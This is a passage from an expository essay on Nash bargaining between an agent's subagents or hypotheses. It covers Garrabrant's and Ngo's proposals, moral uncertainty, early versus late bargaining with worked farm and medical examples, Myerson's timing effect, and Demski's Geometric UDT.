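Garrabrant calls this approach "not entirely crazy" for someone who does not fully trust their own reasoning. The bettor can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to trust a successful method, but someone who makes mistakes may also misapply the rule. Permanently deferring to the market limits the damage. This is a reason to protect a subagent as insurance against errors in updating, but it would matter little for an agent that updated perfectly.

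### Protecting a share in each possible world

A subagent may also want its share in the world it actually lives in, not just on average across possible worlds. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines a person two thirds of whom wants to save the world and one third of whom wants to play video games. Nash bargaining over the person's time assigns two thirds of it to saving the world. The world-saving part then proposes working in the worlds where the person has the most power to help and playing games in the others.

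Suppose there are five kinds of world, and work does one unit of good per day in the first, two in the second, and so on up to five. If the two parts bargain over all five at once, they agree to play games all the time in the first two and work all the time in the other three. The part that likes games gets 40% of the time on average, which is more than before, but it gets none in three of the five worlds.

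Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents what the part wants. Someone who feels like playing a game wants to play it in this world, and a counterpart playing more in another world does not compensate them. He therefore divides the gaming part into five, one for each world, and gives each a fifteenth of the bargaining power. Work now takes none of the time in the first world and 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of it in the others, so games get at least a fifth of the time in every world. Work does as much good in total as it did when it took two thirds of the time in every world, while the average time for games rises from a third to about 46%.

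The subagent that wants to save the world gets no time in the first world, but it accepts this because it cares about the total good done across all five worlds. How much the Nash solution protects a preference therefore depends on whether we model that preference as one subagent or several.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, extends the idea of sharing control between possible selves to past selves. His *Coalitional agency* (2024) describes an agent's goals as subagents that bargain as the agent learns. The agent has some reason to make its goals simpler and more consistent, but the existing subagents have an interest in surviving. Even "dumb" subagents may keep significant influence that they locked in before others became highly intelligent. Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect what he does. He also compares such an agent to the United States, which began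 as a coalition of states and has since had to balance their rights against the benefits of central power.

In 2025, Ngo argued that merging subagents into a single expected-utility maximizer is too inflexible. If Alice and Bob value each additional piece of cake as much as the last, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to one of them unless the weights are exactly equal. If they are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one person. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also have a strong reason to back out. They also can't make the agent value fairness between them, because a weighted sum contains only their original utilities.

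Ngo also argues that subagents usually have to take each other's word for what they want, and that a weighted sum rewards those who lie. He adds that subagents can't foresee every decision they will face, so they can't bargain over a complete policy. He would have them bargain over decision procedures instead, such as assigning different kinds of decision to different subagents, voting, or having one subagent divide what is at stake and the other choose a share first.

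The more detailed version of Ngo's proposal uses prediction markets to set the agent's beliefs, auctions to choose its plans and votes to decide its values. A subagent that predicts badly would still lose influence over beliefs. Ngo cites Critch's work as evidence that bargaining will tend to produce something like a prediction market. His proposal and the case for betting differ mainly on whether a subagent that loses bets on facts should also lose influence over goals.

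Commenters challenged Ngo's case against merging. One pointed out that if Alice and Bob value every piece of cake equally, they should be happy for the agent to give all the cake to whoever is easier to supply. If each is equally likely to be that person, each gets slightly more than twice as much cake half the time, which is better on average than an even split. If each additional piece matters less to them, a weighted sum can already divide the cake between them. Ngo accepted these points but replied that the arrangement fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Both would be tempted to misreport how easy they are to supply, and one might back out after learning that no more cake was coming.

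Another commenter argued that two AI systems should want a Pareto-optimal merger. As in the Critch–Russell theorem, the result is an expected-utility maximizer, although they may have to toss a coin to decide which one. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. A couple could avoid inconsistent decisions if one spouse decided everything and gave proper weight to the other's wishes. The other spouse would be right to refuse, because nothing would hold the first to doing so. Each therefore keeps some power, even if their decisions sometimes clash.

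Another suggestion was that two AI systems could remove the need for trust by jointly supervising the construction of a successor and giving it their resources. Ngo thought this could work if both had explicit utility functions, but not if their goals were hidden inside neural networks that nobody could interpret. Even with explicit goals, one system might change its goals before the merger to get a better deal. His case for guaranteed shares therefore depends on obstacles to honesty and commitment, and weakens as agents get better at overcoming them.

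The same obstacles could undermine the guaranteed shares. Ngo asks what would make an agreement between subagents binding, since a wiser later agent may be under great pressure to break commitments made by a badly mistaken earlier version. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep its own. Keeping those promises may also require little sacrifice from an agent that has since become much more capable. He calls the whole approach speculative and vague, and one commenter complained that it lacks a precise account of what a goal is.

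### Shares for moral theories

Philosophers have made similar proposals for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt model the theories as parties to a Nash bargain and give each a bargaining weight that reflects the person's confidence in it. Patrick Kaczmarek, Harry Lloyd and Michael Plant defend dividing resources between theories in proportion to that confidence. A donor who is 70% confident in one theory and 30% in another would start by assigning them $700 and $300 of a $1,000 donation.

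The subagents in these proposals differ mainly in their values. Two that represent different theories may agree about everything a donation will achieve and still disagree about whether it is worth making. They then have nothing to bet on, and the one with the smaller share does not have it because of bad predictions. Its share is therefore easier to defend than that of a subagent whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong.

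### Three kinds of guarantee

Writers who want to protect subagents may have in mind a floor on influence weight, a fixed budget or a minimum expected payoff. A floor keeps a subagent's weight in the agent's decisions from falling below a set level. A fixed budget is an amount or proportion of some resource that a subagent can spend as it likes and can't lose by predicting badly. A minimum expected payoff ensures that, by the subagent's own beliefs, the agent's policy is worth at least a set amount to it.

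With Alice and Bob's original cake, three kinds of guarantee give Alice very different results. If she has a guaranteed influence weight of 20% and Bob has the rest, a robot that applies these weights will give Bob the whole cake every time, because her weight is below one third. If she instead has a budget of one cake in five, she will get one whole cake out of every five. A guaranteed minimum expected payoff of 20 would allow the bet on the cake's colour, because Alice expects 27 from it, but she would get nothing if the cake were green. This bet is also the Nash solution with equal exponents if they get no cake without a deal.

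Under Weerahandi and Zidek's Nash solution, no member expects a lower payoff than if the group had done nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargain gives moral theories the same kind of protection. Garrabrant's division of the gaming part does something similar by ensuring that each of the five gets some time in its own world. Under Kelly betting, too, no one expects to end up worse off, because nobody has to take a bet that looks unfavourable by their own odds, but it provides neither a floor nor a fixed budget.

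Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant guarantee each theory a budget. Ngo's locked-in influence is closest to a guaranteed minimum, though he does not specify its size, and his prediction markets would not extend it to beliefs. Half-Kelly betting sets each subagent's budget at a fixed proportion of its wealth. This also acts as a minimum, since each subagent's influence on the next bet depends on its wealth. Of these arrangements, only half-Kelly betting preserves a subagent's influence over factual judgements after it has repeatedly lost bets about them.

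## Bargaining before or after the evidence arrives

Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake is also a Nash solution, so Nash bargaining alone does not protect a subagent that predicts badly. The subagent also needs the chance to bargain again after the evidence arrives. In ex ante bargaining, the subagents agree on a complete policy before the evidence arrives and must keep to it afterwards. In interim bargaining, they bargain again after each piece of evidence, using their updated beliefs. Mongin and Pivato describe a similar choice in welfare economics, where a society can respect what its members want before they know how things will turn out, or what they want once they know.

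### The cake before and after

Alice and Bob get no cake without a deal, so the Nash solution maximizes the product of their expected utilities. If they bargain before anyone has seen the cake, the bet gives a product of 27 × 27 = 729, and an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. Giving Alice the whole cake if it's red and splitting it evenly if it's green gives 29 × 18 = 522. Choosing between policies at random doesn't beat the bet either, so they agree to bet.

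Now suppose they bargain only after seeing that the cake is red. Giving the whole cake to either of them scores 30 × 0 = 0 and halving it scores 400, so they halve it. They would do the same with a green cake. Alice was right about the colour but gets no extra cake for it, because the formula includes only what each of them can still gain.

Before they see the cake, each expects 27 from bargaining immediately and 20 from waiting. Once they see it, whoever lost the bet will wish they had waited. If they had disagreed too little for the bet to be worthwhile, they would have chosen the even split whether they bargained before or after seeing the cake.

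An ex ante Nash solution is Pareto-optimal, so it follows the Critch–Russell rule for some pair of starting weights, which are equal here. The bargain sets these weights, and influence then shifts as it does when bets decide it. In interim bargaining, each subagent has the same exponent in every new bargain, whatever its record. Garrabrant's half-Kelly bettor similarly redivides the money equally after each bet. The two views therefore differ more on when to bargain than on Nash's formula.

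### The Nash planner

The effect of timing is easiest to isolate when the parties want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) studies a group of experts in this position. One example is the debate over whether capital punishment deters murder. Estimates of the effect of each execution range from 20 lives saved to 60 lives lost, across models that differ only in plausible assumptions.

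The experts share a utility function and know each other's priors. They disagree about which state of the world is true, but agree on how likely each possible observation would be in each state. They must choose a treatment, such as a medical procedure or a public policy, and the status quo continues if they can't agree.

Write δ(θ) for how much better a treatment is than the status quo if the true state is θ, and pᵢ(θ) for the probability that expert i gives to that state. Expert i's expected gain gᵢ is the average of δ(θ) over all the states, using expert i's probabilities. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

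log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ.

If δ(θ) rises slightly, log gᵢ rises by pᵢ(θ)/gᵢ times as much. The whole sum therefore rises by p₁(θ)/g₁ + … + pₙ(θ)/gₙ times as much. We can treat these rates as prices for improvements in each state. Because the set of options is convex, the treatment that maximizes the sum of logarithms also has the highest total value at its own prices. Rescaling the prices to add up to 1 turns them into a probability distribution:

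π(θ) = m₁p₁(θ) + … + mₙpₙ(θ), with each mᵢ proportional to 1/gᵢ.

This is a mixture prior. The experts choose as if a single planner, whom Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call the "Nash planner", were maximizing expected utility with prior π. As in any Nash bargain, the party that expects to gain least has the largest weight, which here is the most pessimistic expert.

The farmer's subagents put the chance of a dry summer at 90% and 30%. They agreed to plant the dry-weather crop with 81% probability, which gave the first an expected gain of 0.75 and the second 0.375. Their weights are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and the planner's prior for a dry summer is 0.9/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 50%. At 50%, the planner is indifferent between the two crops, which is why the farmer can randomize. If the second subagent's estimate fell to 28%, an expected-utility maximizer with fixed weights would no longer be indifferent.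 The bargainers would instead plant the dry-weather crop with 76% probability, and their weights would change just enough to keep the planner's prior at 50%.

The planner's prior also depends on the payoffs. If the dry-weather crop were worth twice as much in a dry summer, the farmer would always plant it. The first subagent would expect 1.8 and the second 0.6, so their weights would be 1/4 and 3/4 and the pooled chance of a dry summer would be 45%. The farmer's apparent opinion about the weather would change because the price of a crop had changed. People who think that probabilities should depend only on evidence will object to this. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider it an advantage of bargaining, because the usual statistical methods for averaging models don't take payoffs into account.

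Once the experts agree on a policy, their weights change only according to the Critch–Russell rule. Each observation multiplies the ratio of one expert's weight to another's by the Bayes factor, which is the probability the first expert gave the observation divided by the probability the second gave it. Bargaining before the evidence arrives therefore produces a single pooled prior for the problem at hand, which the planner updates by Bayes' rule.

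This relies on the experts sharing a utility function. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo note that when the experts also want different things, no single belief describes their bargain. The Critch–Russell construction handles that case by giving each party's model its own utility function.

### How late bargaining wastes evidence

Suppose the farmer can now divide her field between the two crops. She plants each crop on its best plots first, so the harvest equals the square root of the share of the field planted with the right crop. One subagent puts the chance of a dry summer at 90% and the other at 10%. Before planting, they will hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of summer.

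If they bargain before the forecast, their positions are symmetrical, so they start with equal weights. The first subagent gave a forecast of drought a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the second gave it 26%. These become their weights if the forecast is for drought. If they bargain only after hearing it, their weights depend instead on how much each expects to gain from the agreement:

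| After a forecast of drought | Bargain before the forecast | Bargain after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the subagent that expected a dry summer | 74% | 44% |
| Weight of the subagent that expected a wet summer | 26% | 56% |
| Pooled chance of a dry summer | 80% | 60% |
| Share of the field for the dry-weather crop | 94% | 69% |

The subagent that expected a wet summer still thinks one is more likely than not, so it expects less from a field planted mostly for drought. Interim bargaining therefore gives it the larger weight, raising its influence from half to 56% even though the forecast was evidence against its view.

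A forecast of a wet summer has the mirror-image effect. In both dry and wet summers, the harvest averaged over the two forecasts is 0.82 under the early bargain and 0.78 under the late one. Both subagents want a large harvest, and the late bargain gives them a smaller one on average, whichever of them is right about the weather.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that this happens whenever there are two possible states, at least two experts have different priors, at least one possible observation is more likely in one state than in the other, and the set of achievable payoffs is strictly convex with a smooth edge. The last condition ensures that a small change in the pooled belief always changes the best choice slightly.

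Interim bargaining underreacts to evidence in the following sense. The strength of an observation is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is in one state than in the other. If the ratio is above some threshold, interim bargainers choose a treatment that does less well in the first state than the ex ante solution would. If the ratio is below the threshold, they choose one that does less well in the other state.

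Under the same conditions, interim bargaining is also "inadmissible", which means that some other rule does better whichever state is the true one. The proof uses a standard result that a rule is admissible only if it is the best rule for some single prior. In the farmer's case, a forecast of drought multiplies the odds of a dry summer by four, and a forecast of rain divides them by four. Any single prior would therefore give odds 16 times as high after a forecast of drought as after a forecast of rain. The interim bargainers act on odds of about 3 to 2 after a forecast of drought and 2 to 3 after a forecast of rain, which differ by a factor of only about 2.2, so no single prior could lead to both choices.

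The fourth condition excludes some simple decisions, such as one where the farmer must plant her whole field with one crop, because her achievable payoffs then have straight edges. Suppose the subagents who put the chance of a dry summer at 90% and 30% face this decision with the same forecast. If they bargain early, they follow the forecast and get a good harvest 80% of the time in either kind of summer. If they bargain late and the forecast is for rain, they still plant the dry-weather crop with 16% probability. This raises their success in dry summers to 83% but lowers it to 67% in wet ones. They underreact to the forecast, but no other rule would do better in both kinds of summer.

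For two experts and any number of states, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove a weaker result. If the experts disagree enough about which observations to expect, and the problem is otherwise well behaved, then some ex ante agreement is better than interim bargaining under both experts' priors. Starting from the interim choices, they can shift the treatment towards the first expert's preference after an observation that the first considers relatively likely, and towards the second's preference after one that the second considers relatively likely. Each gives way where they expect to lose least. The agreement works as an internal bet, but they need no money to make it.

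These proofs also assume a shared utility function. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect that similar results hold without it but have not proved them. In the cake example, Alice and Bob would both expect to do worse from the late bargain, given their original beliefs, but it does not leave both of them worse off whichever colour the cake is. If the cake is red, switching from the even split to the bet gives Alice 10 more and Bob 20 less. Subagents that are rival hypotheses about a common goal therefore have a stronger reason to bargain early than subagents that want different things.

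### Hard choices

Interim bargaining can do more damage when any party can block a change. In an example that Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call "hard choices", two experts can keep the status quo or adopt one of two new medical procedures. Each procedure is better than the status quo in one state and does greater harm in the other. Let the gain be 1 and the loss 2:

| | Status quo | Procedure A | Procedure B |
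|---|---|---|---|
| State A is true | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| State B is true | 0 | −2 | 1 |

One expert is 90% sure of state A and the other is 90% sure of state B. Each wants the procedure that suits their view and expects it to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Each would veto the other's choice, so without further evidence they keep the status quo.

They can collect signals about which state is true, and each signal is right 80% of the time. A signal for A is four times as likely in state A as in state B. Each signal for B cancels one for A, so the likelihood ratio is 4 if A is one signal ahead, 16 if it is two ahead and 64 if it is three ahead.

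If the experts bargain before seeing any signals, symmetry gives them equal weights, and the pooled prior is 50% for each state. A planner with this prior should adopt procedure A if state A becomes more than twice as likely as state B, because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. This happens once the signals for A outnumber the signals for B by one.

If they bargain afterwards, the expert who favoured B must also expect to gain from procedure A. That requires the expert's probability of state A to be above two thirds, or odds of more than 2 to 1. The expert began with odds of 9 to 1 against state A, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 2 × 9 = 18. A lead of two signals raises the probability to only 64%, so the lead must be at least three.

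The cost of waiting depends on how many signals they will see. The average payoffs are the same in both states:

| Signals observed | Bargain before the signals | Bargain after the signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

With one or two signals, late bargainers never leave the status quo. As the number of signals grows, both methods approach the maximum payoff of 1, because enough evidence will persuade either expert. Stronger priors delay this. If the experts were each 99% sure, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 198, which takes a lead of four signals. If they were certain, no evidence would move them and they would always keep the status quo.

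A group can underreact to evidence even without a veto. In the divided field example, both of the farmer's subagents gain from any planting, so neither has reason to veto one. In the hard-choices example, the veto also prevents the group from responding at all to a range of evidence. Guaranteeing that no party will ever accept a deal it currently expects to lose by can therefore be much more harmful than guaranteeing this only when the bargain is first struck.

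### Myerson's timing effect

The outcome of Nash bargaining can depend on timing even if the parties agree about every probability. Suppose Alice and Bob will toss a fair coin and then divide 100 chips. If the coin lands heads, each chip is worth $1 to Alice and $3 to Bob. If it lands tails, each chip is worth $3 to Alice and $1 to Bob. Each wants as much money as possible on average, and they get nothing without a deal.

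If they bargain after the toss, they take 50 chips each. One gets $50 and the other $150, so before the toss each can expect $100. If they bargain before the toss, they agree to give all the chips to whoever values them more. Each then has an even chance of $300 and can expect $150.

A rule that maximizes the total number of dollars would give the chips to the same person whether it was applied before or after the toss. A rule is "linear" if deciding before a chance event gives the parties the same expected utilities as deciding after it. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed that the only Pareto-optimal linear rules are utilitarian ones, which maximize a weighted sum of utilities. For two parties, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that the linear rules are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties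 in an egalitarian way.

The argument from linearity works only if everyone assigns the same odds. When priors differ, even a utilitarian rule with fixed weights can give different results before and after the evidence arrives. This is why a robot that applied such a rule after seeing the cake could not carry out Alice and Bob's bet.

Utilitarian rules also need a common scale for utility, such as dollars. Without one, parties could manipulate a simple sum by rescaling the utility functions they declare, as Pivato (2007) points out in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. The relative utilitarian solution avoids this by measuring each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal, then adding the fractions.

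*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) derives the relative utilitarian solution by replacing Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives the same solution from the idea that randomizing between actions should leave a group neither better nor worse off, a condition the Nash solution violates.

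But the rescaling itself can depend on timing. If Alice and Bob rescale after the coin toss, each chip is worth one hundredth of the maximum to both of them, so the sum is the same however they divide the chips. If they rescale before the toss, the sum is highest when all the chips go to whoever values them more. Subagents that want to use a sum to avoid the timing effect therefore have to fix a common scale in advance and keep it.

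Alice and Bob both gained by bargaining over the chips early, but under the Nash solution one party can do better by waiting. Suppose that after heads they divide 100 chips, each worth $1 to either of them, and after tails they can agree to release a $100 prize that only Alice can use. If they bargain before the toss, Bob gets all the chips and each expects $50. If they wait, they share the chips equally after heads, so Alice expects $75 and Bob $25.

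Myerson's second theorem concerns rules under which nobody expects to lose by deciding early. If such a rule is also Pareto-optimal and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The Nash solution is Pareto-optimal and satisfies independence, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so a subagent will sometimes expect to gain by waiting. Even subagents that can commit themselves may therefore disagree about when to do so.

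### Can the parts of one agent commit?

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo treat ex ante bargaining as an ideal and consider interim bargaining more realistic in many settings. To commit to an ex ante agreement, a group has to plan for every observation it might make and then resist every attempt to renegotiate. They give pre-analysis plans as a case where such commitment is possible. Before seeing their data, researchers write down how they will analyse it, and some journals and government agencies hold them to that plan.

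A single agent may have no outside body to enforce its agreements, but its designer can sometimes enforce them. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob choose the robot's policy before it sees the cake, and the robot then carries that policy out. A person has to rely on weaker methods, such as putting money into an account that a later self can't open. Without any such enforcement, the subagents will bargain again and the agent will abandon its original plan. A trader might be able to exploit that change.

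How much enforcement the agreement needs depends on what happens when the subagents disagree about changing it. In the hard-choices example, if the experts agreed on the ex ante rule and have seen a single signal for A, the expert who favoured B now expects procedure A to lose about 1.08 and would like to cancel it. The other expects it to gain about 0.92 and would refuse to cancel. No alternative suits them both, because an ex ante solution remains Pareto-optimal by the parties' updated beliefs. The plan will therefore survive without outside enforcement if changing it requires everyone's consent, but it will fail at this point if carrying it out does.

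The subagents may be able to agree on a general rule instead of listing an action for every possible observation. In the hard-choices example, the rule "adopt whichever procedure has more signals in its favour, and keep the status quo if they tie" covers every possible set of signals. More generally, subagents with the same utility function can agree on a pooled prior and use Bayes' rule to update it on whatever they observe. This partly answers Ngo's objection that subagents can't foresee every decision they will face. But the Nash planner's weights depend on the options and payoffs, so a pooled prior that was a fair bargain for the expected decisions may not be fair for a decision nobody foresaw.

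A subagent can also bargain over evidence only if it exists before the evidence arrives. If a scientist thinks of a new hypothesis only after seeing an experiment's results, no earlier agreement can include it, and someone has to decide its starting weight. Similarly, an agent whose parts begin to bargain today has already seen a lot of evidence. The parts can still make a binding agreement about what they will learn from now on, which secures the gains from their remaining disagreements. They could also ask what they would have agreed to before seeing the evidence they already have, but a subagent that would have lost those bets has no reason to accept the result.

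## What each part gets without a deal, and who counts as a part

The Nash solution depends on how an agent is divided into subagents and what each would get without a deal. Two countries negotiating a tariff usually know who the parties are and what will happen if the talks fail, but when the parts of one agent bargain, someone has to decide both.

### Choosing a disagreement point

The farmer who must plant her whole field with one crop, and whose subagents put the chance of a dry summer at 90% and 30%, shows how much the disagreement point matters. With equal exponents, the Nash solution depends on it as follows:

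| If the subagents fail to agree | Probability of planting the dry-weather crop under the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| She plants nothing | 81% |
| Each subagent gets the payoff it expects from the crop it likes less | 50% |
| A fair coin decides which subagent chooses the crop | 50% |
| She plants the wet-weather crop, as she always has | 0% |

In the last case, the second subagent vetoes every change because it expects to lose from any of them. The outcome in the second row could never happen, because the subagents dislike different crops and she can plant only one. It can still serve as a zero point.

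Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same problem with moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. We just have to pick a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. One candidate is the "anti-utopia point", where each theory gets its lowest available payoff, as in the second row. Another is the "random dictator", which picks one theory at random, with probability equal to the person's confidence in it, and does what that theory recommends. The disagreement point could also be an option defined outside the bargain, such as doing nothing.

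If two theories rank only two options and disagree about which is better, bargaining from the anti-utopia point gives the same result as the random dictator, which is why the second and third rows match. With a third option, the results can differ. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each theory assigns 1 to its top option, 0 to the other theory's top option, and 0.7 to a compromise. Bargaining selects the compromise if the person's confidence in each theory is between 30% and 70%, but a random dictator never does.

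In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each theory a share of the person's resources, which it can still spend if it refuses every trade. One critic objected that an account of moral uncertainty should explain why these shares ought to match the person's confidence in each theory, not assume it.

### Geometric UDT

In November 2025, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed Geometric UDT, one of the most explicit schemes for bargaining between hypotheses. It builds on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its original prior and follows that policy whatever it observes.

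UDT's supporters often illustrate it with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who can predict what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. After tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. After heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses to pay, because paying would now lose it $100 and gain it nothing. An agent that follows UDT pays, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

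In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), Omega makes the same offer about the same coin toss every week. UDT still recommends paying, so an agent that saw tails would pay $100 a week forever to benefit a world where the coin landed heads. Demski suspects that many people would pay for the first few weeks and eventually feel foolish.

Geometric UDT is meant to lie between never updating and always updating. It first divides the agent's prior into hypotheses, which act as subagents. It then takes the policy of an agent that simply updates on the evidence as the fallback, so each hypothesis's disagreement point is what it expects from that policy. Finally, it chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback policy b:

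(E₁[u | π] − E₁[u | b]) × … × (Eₙ[u | π] − Eₙ[u | b]).

Here Eᵢ is an average under hypothesis i, and a policy is eligible only if it leaves no hypothesis worse off than the fallback. In a second version, each gain is raised to the power of its hypothesis's prior probability.

The hypotheses strike this bargain before the agent sees any evidence, so the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal and is also optimal under some single prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior that the agent started with. The fallback ensures that each hypothesis expects at least as much utility as it would from an agent that updates.

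In a single counterfactual mugging, Geometric UDT refuses to pay. The fallback policy is to refuse, and the tails hypothesis would lose $100 by agreeing to pay. The heads hypothesis would gain a lot from that agreement but has nothing to offer the tails hypothesis in return.

The two hypotheses can trade if a second predictor makes an offer in the other direction. For example, it might ask for $100 after heads, and pay $150 after tails if the agent would have paid after heads. If the agent randomizes, both predictors scale their rewards by the probability that the agent pays them. UDT recommends accepting both offers, which is worth $9,900 to the heads hypothesis and $50 to the tails hypothesis. Under Geometric UDT with equal exponents, the agent always pays the second predictor but pays Omega with a probability of only 75.5%. This is worth $7,450 to the heads hypothesis and $74.50 to the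 tails hypothesis. The fair prior for this policy gives tails a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, although both hypotheses started at one half.

The choice of fallback can decide whether there is any deal. In a sketch from 2024, Demski imagined an agent with $500 that receives five of Omega's offers about one coin toss. He set the fallback at $0. Accepting two offers leaves the agent with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Accepting three gives 6.1 million, so the agent stops at two. But an agent that simply updates would refuse all five and keep its $500. If that is the fallback, every payment leaves the tails hypothesis worse off, so the agent never pays.

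In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one critic argued that paying only some of the time does not remove the dilemma, because the agent must still either update or not in each case. Demski replied that an agent facing many such cases can get some of the gains without sacrificing too much in any one branch.

### Learning what people value

Demski's main example of Geometric UDT is a machine that must learn what people value. It starts out thinking that people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whichever they value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so even an agent that follows UDT will act on what it learns.

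This changes if each hypothesis also assigns value to what the machine would have done had the other been true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If each gives equal weight to both cases, always making rainbows is worth 200 to the rainbow hypothesis and nothing to the puppy hypothesis, an average of 100. Making whichever people value still averages 95. UDT therefore recommends making rainbows even after the machine has learned that people value puppies.

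Under Geometric UDT, the fallback policy makes puppies or rainbows, whichever people value, which is worth 100 to one hypothesis and 90 to the other. Any change that helped one hypothesis would hurt the other, so the machine sticks with the fallback. The hypotheses could trade if puppies were worth 180 in the rainbow world and rainbows were worth 200 in the puppy world. The machine could then make puppies in the first and rainbows in the second, and both hypotheses would get twice as much.

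One commenter objected that if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, it doesn't matter which is true, and the machine should make whatever is easiest. Demski agreed that this would be right if people had an even mixture of the two goals. But if they have one goal and don't know which, always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turned out to value puppies.

### The link to open-minded updatelessness

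Geometric UDT grew out of earlier work on agents that commit themselves before they have thought of everything. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the shared aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. *Open-minded updatelessness*, the original proposal by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, holds that an agent that thinks of a hypothesis late should give it the prior probability it ought to have had at the start. The agent should then switch to the policy that would have been best under the revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

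In their example, a driver plays Chicken against an opponent who can predict her policy. If he drives straight at her, she loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. If he swerves, she loses nothing. She commits to never swerving, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. When he drives straight at her anyway, it occurs to her that some opponents never swerve, whatever they predict. If she now thinks her prior probability of facing such an opponent should have been more than 10%, she should swerve.

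An ordinary opponent could exploit this by driving straight at her just to make her think of the possibility. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they choose optimality.

Geometric UDT keeps the idea that an agent can depart from its original prior without fully updating. In a comment on the 2024 essay, one of the creators of open-minded updatelessness said its agents were supposed to revise their priors after thinking of new possibilities or reflecting on how to set priors. Demski's agent revises its prior through bargaining between hypotheses it already has. If it later thinks of a new hypothesis, it still needs some other way to decide how much bargaining power that hypothesis gets.

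### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Demski concedes that Geometric UDT has trouble with hypotheses whose utility functions are exact opposites. For example, one hypothesis's utility might rise with the number of statues while another's falls by the same amount. Any gain over the fallback for one is then a loss for the other. Eligible policies can't leave either worse off, so neither can gain, and the product of all the hypotheses' gains is zero under every eligible policy. Even if two other hypotheses could each gain 10 from an unrelated trade, the product would be 10 × 10 × 0 × 0, the same as without the trade. Using prior probabilities as exponents doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

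A commenter asked whether the agent could ignore the opposed pair. If it left their gains out of the product but still protected them from losses, the other two hypotheses could make their trade. This works less well for a pair that is only nearly opposed. Suppose one policy gives the statue hypotheses 0.01 each and the other two 10 each, while a second policy gives them 0.02 each and 6 each. The product is 0.01 for the first policy and 0.0144 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. The other two hypotheses then gain 40% less than they would if the pair were exactly opposed and left out of the product.

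Ignoring pairs fails completely if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because any change that benefits one hypothesis then harms another. Demski thinks this will be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses. He suggests looking for policies that are Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one.

Suppose there are five opposed pairs, and in each pair one hypothesis has a probability of 19% and the other 1%. A coalition of the five more likely hypotheses has a 95% chance of including the true one. If the true hypothesis is not in the coalition, it loses as much as its opposite gains. The agent would also have stopped protecting the least likely hypotheses, which most need a guaranteed share.

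The agent could instead lower the disagreement point. If bargaining starts from the anti-utopia point, both statue hypotheses can gain from a number of statues between their two extremes. With equal exponents, they settle halfway, and with exponents of 19% and 1%, they settle 95% of the way towards the likelier one's ideal. The other hypotheses can then make their trade. But the hypotheses are no longer guaranteed what they would have got from an agent that updates.

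A hypothesis can also block a trade without having an exact opposite. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a "Lizard World" whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on all evidence. Demski asked whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring such a "greedy" hypothesis. Under Geometric UDT, the fallback policy already earns the lizards' full reward, so the Lizard World hypothesis would veto any deal that included paying Omega unless the other hypotheses could offer it something worth more than that reward.

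### Dividing the agent into parts

Garrabrant's example of saving the world and playing video games shows how the division into parts can change the result. If pᵢ is the share of time spent working in world i, where work does i units of good per day, the total good done is

W = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

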